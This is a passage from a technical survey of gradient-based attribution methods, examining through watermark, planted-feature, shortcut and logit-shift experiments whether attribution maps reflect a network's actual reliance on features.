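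A method can also pass a shuffled-label test because of how it is constructed. Gupta and Arora compute a gradient-times-input map for every label, and keep a pixel only if the chosen label has the highest positive score or the lowest negative score there. After they trained a network on permuted MNIST labels, the ordinary map still showed a 3 and theirs did not. When the scores for ten labels are close to random, the chosen label seldom meets this condition, so most of the map is blank. The procedure may usefully filter out strokes that count toward every digit, but a blank map is not evidence that the memorizing network does not use the strokes.

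### A watermark with three training histories

Permuting every label replaces the whole task. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, changed the consistency of a single pattern and left the rest of the task intact. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the confounded version, a pale translucent logo with some text lies across the upper part of 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In the balanced version it lies across half the images of each class. The third version has no watermarks. ("Confounded" is their term for a watermark linked to the class, and is unrelated to confounds of an attribution score.)

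The classes are equal in size, so the watermark's frequency is 50% of all images in both the confounded and the balanced version. Its consistency with the label "dog" is 80% in the confounded version and 50%, the chance level, in the balanced one. These two versions therefore differ in consistency but not in frequency, while the third version differs from both in frequency as well.

For each version, Clark and colleagues trained 25 convolutional networks, using five divisions of the data and five random starting points. They tested every network on all three kinds of image and measured the AUROC, the probability that the network gives a random dog image a higher score for "dog" than it gives a random cat image. Chance is 50% and a perfect result is 100%.

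| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

Only the networks trained on confounded images depend on the watermark's link to the label. They lose 13 points when the watermark no longer indicates the class, while the networks trained on balanced images do about equally well in every test condition.

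These figures allow a rough estimate of that dependence. Assume that a network's scores for cats and dogs follow two bell curves of equal width and that a watermark shifts every score by the same amount. For the confounded networks, the results on balanced and unmarked images then imply that a watermark moves the score toward "dog" by about 1.75 standard deviations, more than the roughly 1.55 that separate the average dog from the average cat. These two values give a predicted AUROC of 92.8 on confounded images, close to the measured 92.3. For the balanced networks, the estimated net shift is near zero, because their results barely depend on which class carries the watermarks.

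### Importance in the watermarked area

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, but not the plain gradient. Besides integrated gradients, they used Gradient SHAP, which averages similar products of gradients and distances from a baseline, and deconvolution, which sends the output back through the network and discards negative signals. The other two were versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the neurons layer by layer, back to the pixels. They scored every test image twice, once with the watermark and once without.

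Their measure is the relative importance of the watermarked area, or RIW. Let $a_i$ be the absolute score of pixel $i$, averaged over the three color channels. With $D_w = 1{,}983$ watermark pixels in the set $\mathcal{W}$ and $D = 16{,}384$ pixels altogether,

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{W}} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

A value of 1 means that watermark pixels score the same as the average pixel. A value of 2 means that they score twice as much, so that 12% of the pixels hold 24% of the total importance. These are the averages for dog images with a watermark:

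| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | Training without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |

On the same photographs without the watermark, the area scores between 0.97 and 1.24. Adding the watermark therefore raises the area's score in every network, including those for which the watermark carries no information about the class.

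Clark and colleagues summarize the pattern with $R^2$, the share of the variation in RIW that a factor explains. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of a watermark explains 45% for deconvolution and up to 67% for LRP-ε. The kind of training explains 2% or 3% when only the confounded and balanced networks are compared, and they base their claim that a watermark's link to the class has only a marginal effect on this figure. When the networks trained without watermarks are included, it explains between 8% and 31%.

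The 2% to 3% figure understates any effect of training, because the calculation pools images with and without the watermark, and the networks hardly differ on the unmarked ones. In the table, the confounded networks have an RIW about 10% higher than the balanced ones under integrated gradients and 20% higher under LRP-αβ. All five methods gave the confounded networks higher scores on average, so consistency affects the scores in the expected direction. But the effect is small compared with the change in the network's behavior, which went from almost no net shift to a shift larger than the difference between a cat and a dog.

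### Edges and brightness

Clark and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to salience, and support this with two comparisons that involve no network. The first uses a Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbors. Its output is zero where the image is uniform and large where brightness changes abruptly. On watermarked dog images, it produces an RIW of 1.58. The second uses the pixel values themselves as scores and produces 1.39. The balanced networks' scores under most methods, 1.62 to 1.65, are close to the Laplace filter's.

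A map that resembles edges can still depend on the network. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with one small convolutional filter, whose units switch on or off depending on the local pattern of pixels. In a uniform region, nearby units are all in the same state, so the derivative is the same at every pixel, but it changes at an edge because the units' states differ there. An edge-like map can therefore accurately show where the network's derivative changes, though it reveals little about what training added.

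To separate the effects of brightness and edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the study with the color values inverted, so that 1 stood for the darkest shade and 0 for the lightest. Inversion preserves all the information in the image and leaves the edges just as sharp. New networks trained on the inverted values performed almost identically to the originals. The confounded networks, for example, scored 92.2, 78.2 and 85.9 on the three kinds of test image. But the watermark's effect on the attributions reversed for several methods. Adding the watermark now lowered RIW under Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε for every kind of training, and under integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. It still raised RIW under deconvolution and LRP-αβ.

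Multiplication by the input accounts for much of this reversal. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply by the distance from a baseline, here zero, and LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient times input in a common type of network without constant terms. A pale logo has large values in the usual encoding and small ones in the inverted encoding, so inversion shrinks the multiplier for its pixels. Each of these methods estimates the effect of setting a pixel to zero, which turns it black in the usual encoding and white in the inverted one. Turning a pale pixel white changes little, so a low score can be correct for that intervention, but it is a poor measure of how much the network depends on the watermark. The test results suggest that this dependence was the same in both encodings, so the size of a pattern's pixel values is a confound for these methods.

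A second study by Clark and colleagues varied the lightness of whole images, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Dark images make up 25% of the collection in both versions, but their consistency with "animal" is 100% in the confounded version and 50% in the balanced one. The networks trained on the confounded version learned this cue. Their AUROC was 96.8 on confounded images and 64.3 on balanced ones, while the networks trained on the balanced version stayed near 89 on both.

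The attribution measure was the importance of the lightness channel relative to the average for hue, lightness and saturation. Under four of the five methods, lightened images scored higher than ordinary ones and darkened images scored lower, however the network was trained. The size of the pixel values gives an obvious reason for this asymmetry, while the learned association doesn't, because the confounded networks could use darkness as evidence for an animal just as they could use lightness as evidence for a vehicle. Deconvolution, the fifth method, showed no noticeable effect of lightness in the balanced and baseline networks. In the confounded networks, it gave the lightness channel slightly more importance for both dark and light images, as a score that follows a learned dependence should.

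### Salience and real sensitivity

In these studies, the reported scores follow visible properties of the test image much more closely than they follow the link between a pattern and a label. Clark and colleagues go further and describe the attributions as largely independent of the model, but their measurements don't establish that, partly because of how RIW treats the scores.

RIW uses absolute values. Suppose a watermark has two pixels, one raising the score for "dog" by 1 and the other lowering it by 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged (assuming the effects add), but RIW is the same as if each pixel raised the score by 1. A balanced network may well contain such cancelling effects, since it can use some watermark pixels as suppressors to correct the values of the picture underneath. The whole watermark would then have little net effect on the output, even though the network responds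 to each pixel.

RIW is also a ratio, so it stays the same if every attribution in an image doubles. Two networks can therefore have the same RIW even if removing the watermark changes one network's output twice as much as the other's.

The logo received its highest scores in the networks trained without watermarks, which had no chance to learn anything about it. Clark and colleagues count this as evidence for salience, but a network can react strongly to something absent from its training data. Filters that respond to bright edges in fur or whiskers will respond to bright lettering too, and a logo also hides part of the animal. The watermarks did affect these networks, whose AUROC fell from 89.8 on the clean photographs to 84.7 on the same photographs with confounded watermarks. The balanced networks, which had learned to cope with the logo, lost less than a point and had the lowest RIW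 under all five methods. To that extent the scores agree with the networks' behavior, and a visually salient pattern may score highly because the network is sensitive to it.

Clark and colleagues did not report how much each network's output changes when the watermark is removed from an image, which is needed to decide between these explanations. They ran every network on each test photograph with and without the logo, so subtracting one logit from the other would have measured reliance directly. They could also have used these pairs for integrated gradients, with the unmarked photograph as the baseline. Every pixel outside the logo would then score zero, and by completeness the signed scores inside it would add up to the change in output. If removing the logo changed the output equally in two images, but the more conspicuous logo scored higher under the usual zero baseline, salience would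 be inflating the score. AUROC can't replace this comparison because it measures how a network ranks a whole collection of images.

Clark and colleagues were also testing for informativeness, not reliance, and they acknowledge in their discussion that informativeness and novelty may both contribute to the scores. Each of their studies used one basic network design and the default settings of the attribution methods.

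The implication for label consistency is fairly clear despite these gaps. Raising the watermark's consistency from 50% to 80% greatly increased the networks' dependence on it but changed RIW only slightly. These experiments therefore give no sign that consistency inflates attributions beyond what reliance would justify. The same lack of response makes the score a poor detector of learned shortcuts. An auditor using integrated gradients on watermarked dog photographs would find an RIW of 1.80 for networks that treat the watermark as a sign of a dog, 1.64 for those that learned to disregard it, and 2.31 for those trained without it, which could not have learned the shortcut.

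## Planted features whose use by the model is known

The watermark study did not report how much a network's output changed when the same photograph gained or lost its logo. In other experiments, researchers plant a feature in the training data, train a model, and intervene to check whether the model uses the feature. They then compare the attribution scores with the result. A high score for a feature the model ignores is a false alarm, and a low score for one it depends on is a miss. Because the researchers decide where the feature appears, they also know its frequency and label consistency.

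The intervention is necessary because a model may not use every feature that would help it.

### Two perfect predictors, one of them ignored

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one for each class. One image has a rectangle in the center and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other has a round object in the center and another at the lower right edge. After the network had learned to classify both images, the researchers made two copies of each, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network classified both edge objects correctly (100%) but only one of the two central objects (50%), which is no better than guessing.

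Each object appears in every training image of its class and in no image of the other class, so the central and edge objects both have 50% frequency and 100% label consistency. A score that depended only on those two factors would be equal for both objects, while a score that measured reliance would be higher for the edge object.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network ignored the central objects completely. The test doesn't quite support this, because it recorded only the predicted class. Removing a central object didn't change that class, but it may have changed the logit. A picture with nothing at its edge also differs from both training images, so unfamiliarity may have contributed to the poor result on central objects.

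Zhang and colleagues tested attribution methods on networks whose weights they had set by hand, and used the main one to argue that designing the data is not enough. That network counts the pixels of certain colors and uses each count as the logit for that color, so every colored pixel matters equally. It would make a good test for attribution methods because it was never trained. Training frequency and label consistency therefore can't affect the scores, and any error comes from the attribution method or its settings.

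The pass mark was an F1 score of 0.5. This score combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the attribution covers. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background color, a dark gray. With the correct baseline, every background pixel equals its baseline value and so scores zero. Grad-CAM passed for pixels that count toward the chosen color. DeepSHAP, which sends differences from a reference input back through the network, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

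### Forcing a network to use an artifact

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to guarantee reliance in a trained network. They took photographs of two bird species and reassigned the labels, keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. They then added an artifact, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label was positive. Without the artifact, no classifier can expect an accuracy above

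$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

so a network that clearly exceeds this limit must use the artifact. At $r = 0.5$ the birds carry no information about the labels. The chance that a classifier reduced to guessing would get 95% of 200 test images right is about $10^{-44}$.

Using five kinds of artifact (blurring, changes of brightness or hue, pixel noise and watermarks), they trained 100 networks at $r = 0.5$, and 70% of these exceeded 95% accuracy. For each of the successful networks they calculated the share of the total absolute attribution that fell in the region $F$ where the artifact could appear:

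$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. They expected a share close to 100%, but no method consistently came near it. The best was SHAP, which estimates what each feature contributes on average when added to different sets of other features. It placed 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. The other methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to inputs similar to the one being explained.

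In these networks the artifact occurred in about half of the training images, always with the same label. The networks relied on it, but its score still wasn't dominant. Its share also didn't rise reliably during training, although the networks could become more accurate only by using the artifact more. SHAP on watermarks was the clearest exception, and the only combination in which more visible artifacts consistently received a larger share. These results therefore support visual salience as a general explanation less than the watermark study did.

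A share below 100% doesn't prove a miss, however, because this measure, like the one in the watermark study, adds up absolute values. Suppose each pixel of a 50-pixel watermark scores 1, while half of the other 950 pixels score +0.05 and half score −0.05. The other pixels' scores sum to zero, but the watermark's share is only 51%.

Zhou and colleagues then varied $r$ from 0.5 to 1. The artifact remained a perfect predictor throughout, and what changed was how well the bird itself predicted the label. To decide what share the artifact deserved, they used the Shapley value, which here averages what a feature adds to accuracy on its own and what it adds to the other features. For a perfect classifier, the artifact raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1 on its own, and from at most $r$ to 1 when the bird is already available. Its share of the combined contribution is therefore at least

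$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5) + (1-r)\big]}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

This lower limit falls from 100% at $r = 0.5$ to 50% at $r = 1$. All 120 trained networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For watermarks, SHAP's share fell as $r$ rose. The plain gradient's share stayed in the permitted range on images with the watermark but not on those without it. The other artifacts showed no such pattern.

These results are weaker evidence of reliance as $r$ grows. At $r = 1$ the bird alone allows perfect accuracy, so high accuracy doesn't prove that a network uses the artifact. The network could use only one of the two perfect predictors, as the network trained on two images did. An attribution share outside the Shapley range might be correct for such a network. The tests at $r = 0.5$ are stronger evidence because a network needs the artifact to reach high accuracy.

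### A pattern in every image that the network does not need

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, planted a pattern that appears in every image and is unrelated to the label. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square crossed by lines, which looks the same in both classes.

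The square has a frequency of 100% and a consistency of 50%, the chance level. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and almost none of their predictions changed when the experimenters set every pixel in the square's block to zero. By this test, the networks did not rely on the square. Yet the input gradients of the logit highlighted both the square and the digit, in a ResNet (a common type of deep image network) and in a simpler fully connected network.

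Results on a second version of the data suggest that the square's frequency did not inflate its score. In this version, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always above and the square always below. The square is as frequent and as uninformative as before, but the gradients now highlight the digit and mostly not the square. The difference is that half of the original training images had a digit where the square now appears. Shah and colleagues call the effect in the original data feature leakage, because the gradient for one image highlights places where other images carry useful information.

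A simplified example shows how it works. Each input is a list of ten numbers, all zero except for one of the first five, which is $+1$ or $-1$ and equals the label. The classifier

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

gets every case right. Its gradient is 1 at each of the first five positions and 0 at the last five, wherever the nonzero number happens to be. A network with a hidden layer could in principle single out the relevant position. Shah and colleagues nevertheless proved that, for a network of this kind with unlimited width, at least one of the solutions that separate the classes by the widest margin has equally large gradients at all the possible positions. Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved in the same way when they trained them on this data.

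The derivative is correct, because writing a small number into an empty position would change the output, just as drawing part of a digit over the square might change a BlockMNIST prediction. But deleting what is already at those positions has no effect. Gradient times input would solve this problem in the ten-number example, where the empty positions contain zeros, but not in BlockMNIST, where the lines of the square are not blank.

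If reliance means the effect of blanking a region, leakage is a confound, because the training data changed the square's score while the networks' reliance on the square stayed near zero. The relevant frequency is how often *other* useful patterns occurred in the same place.

The training method also affected the gradients. Adversarial training uses inputs slightly altered to make the network fail, which makes the network's predictions harder to disturb. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of networks trained this way highlighted only the digit.

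Shah and colleagues also looked for the problem in ordinary image collections, where nobody knows the relevant pixels in advance. Their DiffROAR test ranks the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients. It then makes two altered collections, one that keeps only the top $k$ percent of pixels and one that keeps only the bottom $k$ percent, and trains a new network on each. If $A_{\text{top}}(k)$ and $A_{\text{bottom}}(k)$ are the resulting test accuracies, then

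$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = A_{\text{top}}(k) - A_{\text{bottom}}(k)$$

A random ranking gives zero on average. For fully connected networks, the result was positive on photographs of house numbers and mostly no better than random on Fashion MNIST. For standard ResNets trained on two collections of object photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the result was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%. In those cases, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive results on all four collections.

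DiffROAR measures how informative the pixels are to a newly trained network, which may rely on different features than the original network did, just as a retrained spam filter might use "winner" in place of "prize". Zhou and colleagues make this objection to retraining tests in general. The BlockMNIST result is better evidence about reliance because the experimenters blanked the square and reran the original networks.

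### Alarms from networks that ignore the artifact

Someone auditing a medical classifier might use an attribution map to check whether the network depends on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. The map is useful for this only if it looks different for a network that doesn't depend on the tag.

An early test, described in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), lacked that comparison. The experimenters placed every bird in their training images against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network scored 97% on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They compared its attribution maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise. The plain gradient scored 0.62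 and integrated gradients 0.70, but two variants, one that squares the gradients and one that takes their variance, scored below 0.08.

All fifteen methods did better, between 0.78 and 0.98, against a second standard, which was the ideal map weighted by the method's own scores for the same background without an animal. Adebayo and colleagues took this as evidence that the methods could identify the background problem. But a method that merely traced the edges of bamboo stems would also do well, since it would trace them in both pictures.

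Zhou and colleagues also dispute the ideal map. They found that a network trained on these images can achieve high accuracy when shown only the animals or only the backgrounds. The 97% accuracy shows that the background was sufficient, but the network may still have used the animals, so a map that highlights part of a dog may be right.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance more carefully and added the missing comparison. They planted one of three artifacts in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. To compute their spurious score, they added the artifact to images that lacked it and that the network assigned to another class. The score is the share of these images that the network then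 moved to the artifact's class. They counted a network as dependent if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three artifacts and every class.

They showed both kinds of network images with the artifact and compared the attribution maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the artifact. For the tag, the SSIM values were:

| Method | Hands: dependent | Hands: normal | Knees: dependent | Knees: normal | Dogs: dependent | Dogs: normal |
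|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation's maps closely resembled the ideal map for dependent networks and almost as closely for normal ones, so an auditor who looked only at the dependent networks might overestimate how well it detects the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient pointed to the tag slightly more strongly in the normal network than in the dependent one. Integrated gradients separated the two kinds of network best on the hand X-rays and hardly at all on the dog photographs.

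These may not all be false alarms. The spurious score counts only changes of class, so a normal network's logits may respond to the tag without changing its decision. SSIM also doesn't measure how large the effect on the output was. Even so, the maps mostly differed little between the two groups, despite a large difference in reliance: the tag changed the predicted class of more than 85% of eligible images in one group and fewer than 10% in the other. The watermark study found the same weak response in networks trained on different data.

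None of the methods reliably indicated dependence on the blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how ready a dog classifier was for use. Among participants with SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 3 for a dependent one. The median was no lower when participants had been warned about possible artifacts.

### Shortcuts in text and graphs

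To plant a feature in text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier exceeded 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Attention weights are part of the model's own calculation, not gradients, so this result doesn't apply to gradient scores.

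Bastings and colleagues tested attribution methods on shortcuts planted in text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). According to Adebayo and colleagues, who used a similar procedure, a method's effectiveness in these tests depended on the task, the shortcut and other properties of the data. A method that succeeds with one planted word therefore needs another test before anyone trusts it with a different kind of shortcut.

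More recent work verifies reliance on naturally occurring shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on MNLI sentence pairs to classify whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A separate language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text contains it, and statistical tests keep the patterns associated with a particular label. Another model then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. If the edits significantly lower the probability of the associated label, the classifier counts as using the pattern.

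In all three training runs of each model, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of its label were ten times as high when the pattern was present.

RoBERTa also showed no reliance on three contradiction patterns that BERT used. The two models learned MNLI from the same examples, so each pattern had the same frequency and consistency for both. A score that measures reliance should therefore be lower in RoBERTa for these three patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava verified reliance without testing attribution methods, but their results provide the known answers that such a test needs. (The two models differ in their earlier training on general text, which the comparison does not control.)

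Not every edit preserved the correct label (94 of 100 checked did). Some edits removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. Whether a pattern counts as "unused" also depends on the edit. On film reviews, none of the 13 sentiment patterns that could be tested showed a significant effect, but the edits had to preserve the sentiment. If an edit replaces "terrible" with "awful" and the prediction stays the same, the classifier doesn't need that word, but deleting it might still change the prediction.

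In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) report a much more favorable result for integrated gradients in graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as papers connected by citations, using both the links and each item's own features. They added an artificial yes-or-no feature to 95% of the items in one class and 5% of the items in every other class. They then trained new models and averaged the absolute integrated gradients over ten varied items from the chosen class. Among hundreds or thousands of features, the planted one ranked first in nine of the 11 combinations of data and model, and second or third in the other two.

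The planted feature was also very frequent in its class, and Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that ranking features by frequency would have found it too. They argue that the gradient further confirms that the model uses the feature. But that is the claim under test, and testing it requires a comparison with a model whose training data contained the feature just as often but which learned to ignore it.

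In another experiment, they compared the gradient and frequency rankings more directly by keeping only the 20 highest-ranked features for each class and measuring how much of the model's accuracy remained. On PubMed, a collection of medical papers, the gradient ranking scored 0.81 and the frequency ranking 0.68. On Cora, another citation network, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77, and on a network of computer science authors they were 0.90 and 0.92. The gradient scores therefore contained some information about the models that frequency lacked, but not on every collection. Each comparison comes from a single training run.

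### Whether the results carry over to natural features

A hospital tag is small, sharply defined and always the same. Natural shortcuts may be spread across an image, vary from case to case or depend on combinations of features, so a method that finds tags may miss them. The failure with blurred backgrounds supports this concern. The concern weakens the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures, because there is little reason to trust a method with subtle artifacts if it can't recognize an obvious one.

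Zhang and colleagues put that reply in formal terms. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models to which a method $\mathcal{A}$ is supposed to apply, and let $M$ measure how well its scores match the features that a model $f$ uses on data $D$. The method is faithful at level $\gamma$ if

$$M(\mathcal{A}(f, D), f, D) \geq \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

A single model that falls below $\gamma$ disproves the general claim, even if that model is highly artificial, but a single model that passes the test doesn't prove that any other model would.

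The argument works against the claim that a method is reliable for all networks. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the method works on the networks people actually train, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-built networks do not fully resemble those. A task that is simple for a person can also be unusually hard for a gradient method. Their color detector responds only within one unit of its target in each color channel. On a straight path from black to the orange they use as an example, its output stays at zero until the last 0.3% of the path. Integrated gradients has to capture the entire change in that stretch, and sampling 50 evenly spaced points could miss it. Trained image classifiers probably respond less abruptly.

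The known answer may also be wrong, because the intervention can produce an input unlike any the model has processed before. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by making their network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colors. They ranked attribution methods with an insertion test, which restores pixels in order of their scores and records the output. The unpredictable reaction lowered the correlation between this ranking and the true one from 0.42 to 0.02. For a deletion test, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. This doubt applies less to a prediction that stays the same after blanking, as in BlockMNIST, than to one that changes.

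Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before any audit, in which the auditor trains models that are certain to use a known feature and checks that the planned attribution method highlights it. This partly answers the objection about simplicity, since the auditor can use the same type of network, kind of data and settings as in the real case. But the results for hospital tags show that the dry run also needs networks that ignore the feature, because otherwise a method that highlights every tag would pass.

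## Gradients that change while the predictions stay the same

The experiments with planted features compared networks that behave differently. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that the gradient of a logit can be almost anything even when every prediction stays fixed. Their proposed explanation for why these gradients usually look sensible anyway involves class typicality, which is how probable an input is among inputs of its class.

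### Adding the same amount to every logit

A classifier with several classes computes a logit $f_i(x)$ for each one and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Now add the same function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit. The factor $e^{g}$ cancels from the probabilities, but the gradient of $g$ remains in the gradient of each logit:

$$\frac{e^{f_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+g}} = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i$$

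$$\nabla_x (f_i + g) = \nabla_x f_i + \nabla_x g$$

For example, suppose the spam filter has two logits and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which count the words "prize" and "meeting". The altered filter below adds $g(x) = -2x_1 + 5x_2$ to both logits.

| | Original filter | Altered filter |
|---|---|---|
| Spam logit | $2x_1$ | $5x_2$ |
| Genuine logit | $x_2$ | $-2x_1 + 6x_2$ |
| Gradient of the spam logit | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
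| Probability of spam, one of each word | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Probability of spam after deleting "prize" | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The two filters make the same prediction for every possible email, and both treat "meeting" as evidence against spam. Yet from the gradient of the spam logit, we would conclude that the original filter uses only "prize" as a sign of spam and the altered one uses only "meeting".

The gradients describe the logits correctly. Deleting "prize" lowers the spam logit by 2 in the original filter and doesn't change it in the altered one. But a single logit doesn't determine the prediction, so measuring reliance by the change in a logit has the same flaw as using the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that pixel-replacement tests record the change in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit.

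Lerma and Lucas (2023) applied the shift to VGG19, an image network, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They summed the activations at the top left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. In the examples they show, Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits moved to the top left corner for both "soccer ball" and "maze", while maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

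Further training would not undo this change, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and its derivative with respect to the added amount is zero. Lerma and Lucas suggest that a similar shift could therefore arise by accident. A penalty on large weights makes that less likely in the last layer. The residuals $p_i - y_i$ add up to zero across the classes, so the gradient of the loss does not change the average of the weights that connect one hidden unit to all the logits. A squared penalty shrinks that average, which is zero at the optimum. The logits then have the same average for every input, which rules out an arbitrary $g$.

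### Scores that the shift cannot affect

One remedy is to take the difference between two logits, which cancels $g$. In the example, $f_{\text{spam}} - f_{\text{genuine}}$ is $2x_1 - x_2$ in both filters, with gradient $(2, -1)$. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) does this for image maps, replacing a single-class map with a contrast between two classes.

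With more than two classes, someone has to choose the comparison. The gradient of the log-probability makes a choice automatically:

$$\nabla_x \ln p_c = \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(\nabla_x f_c - \nabla_x f_k)$$

Every term is a difference, so the shift cancels. The most probable rival classes get the most weight. Multiplying by $p_c$ gives the gradient of the probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same relation for Grad-CAM, where a region that supports all classes equally does not appear in the probability map.

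The drawback is that the weights $p_k$ add up to the label residual, $1 - p_c$, so this gradient shrinks on confident predictions, as the loss gradient did in the one-word filter. *GAUGE* (2026), which describes a method for classifying from several kinds of data, uses the logit for this reason. The log-odds is immune to the shift and avoids this problem too:

$$\nabla_x \ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}\,(\nabla_x f_c - \nabla_x f_k)$$

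These weights add up to 1, so the result is an average of differences and doesn't vanish just because the classifier is confident. With two classes, it is the difference between the logits. The single logit in the one-word filter worked so well because it was already the log-odds of spam. The case for using logits therefore applies to the log-odds in a larger classifier, but not to the logit of one class.

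The same principle applies to outputs other than classes. Some networks predict an angle by outputting a point in the plane and taking its direction from the origin. Moving the point directly away from the origin doesn't change the angle, so *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) removes the part of the gradient along that line before computing the attribution map.

A gradient that the shift doesn't affect can still be unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a small, high-frequency wave, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, but the slope can change by up to 1. The loss gradient is close to zero on confident predictions, so even small irregularities of this kind could dominate a map.

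### A classifier read as a model of its inputs

If the gradient of a logit can be anything, it is puzzling that maps from ordinary networks tend to show the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation starts by treating the logits as a description of how probable each input is. Define a joint density of inputs and labels as

$$p_\theta(x, y=i) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the total equal 1. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each label that is exactly the softmax output, so this density is consistent with everything the classifier predicts. If the $C$ classes are equally common, dividing by $1/C$ gives the density of inputs within a class. Neither $Z$ nor $C$ depends on $x$, so taking logarithms and differentiating leaves

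$$\nabla_x \ln p_\theta(x \mid y=i) = \nabla_x f_i(x)$$

The logit gradient therefore points towards inputs that are more typical of the class, according to this implicit density. Ordinary training rewards only correct label probabilities, so the density may not resemble the real distribution of images. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that the two match to some extent anyway, and that maps look better when they match more closely.

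To test it, they changed the match with a technique called score matching, which minimizes the average squared distance between the gradients of the two log-densities. The true density is unknown, but an equivalent form of the objective doesn't need it:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 f_i(x)\big) + \tfrac12\|\nabla_x f_i(x)\|^2\Big] + \text{constant}$$

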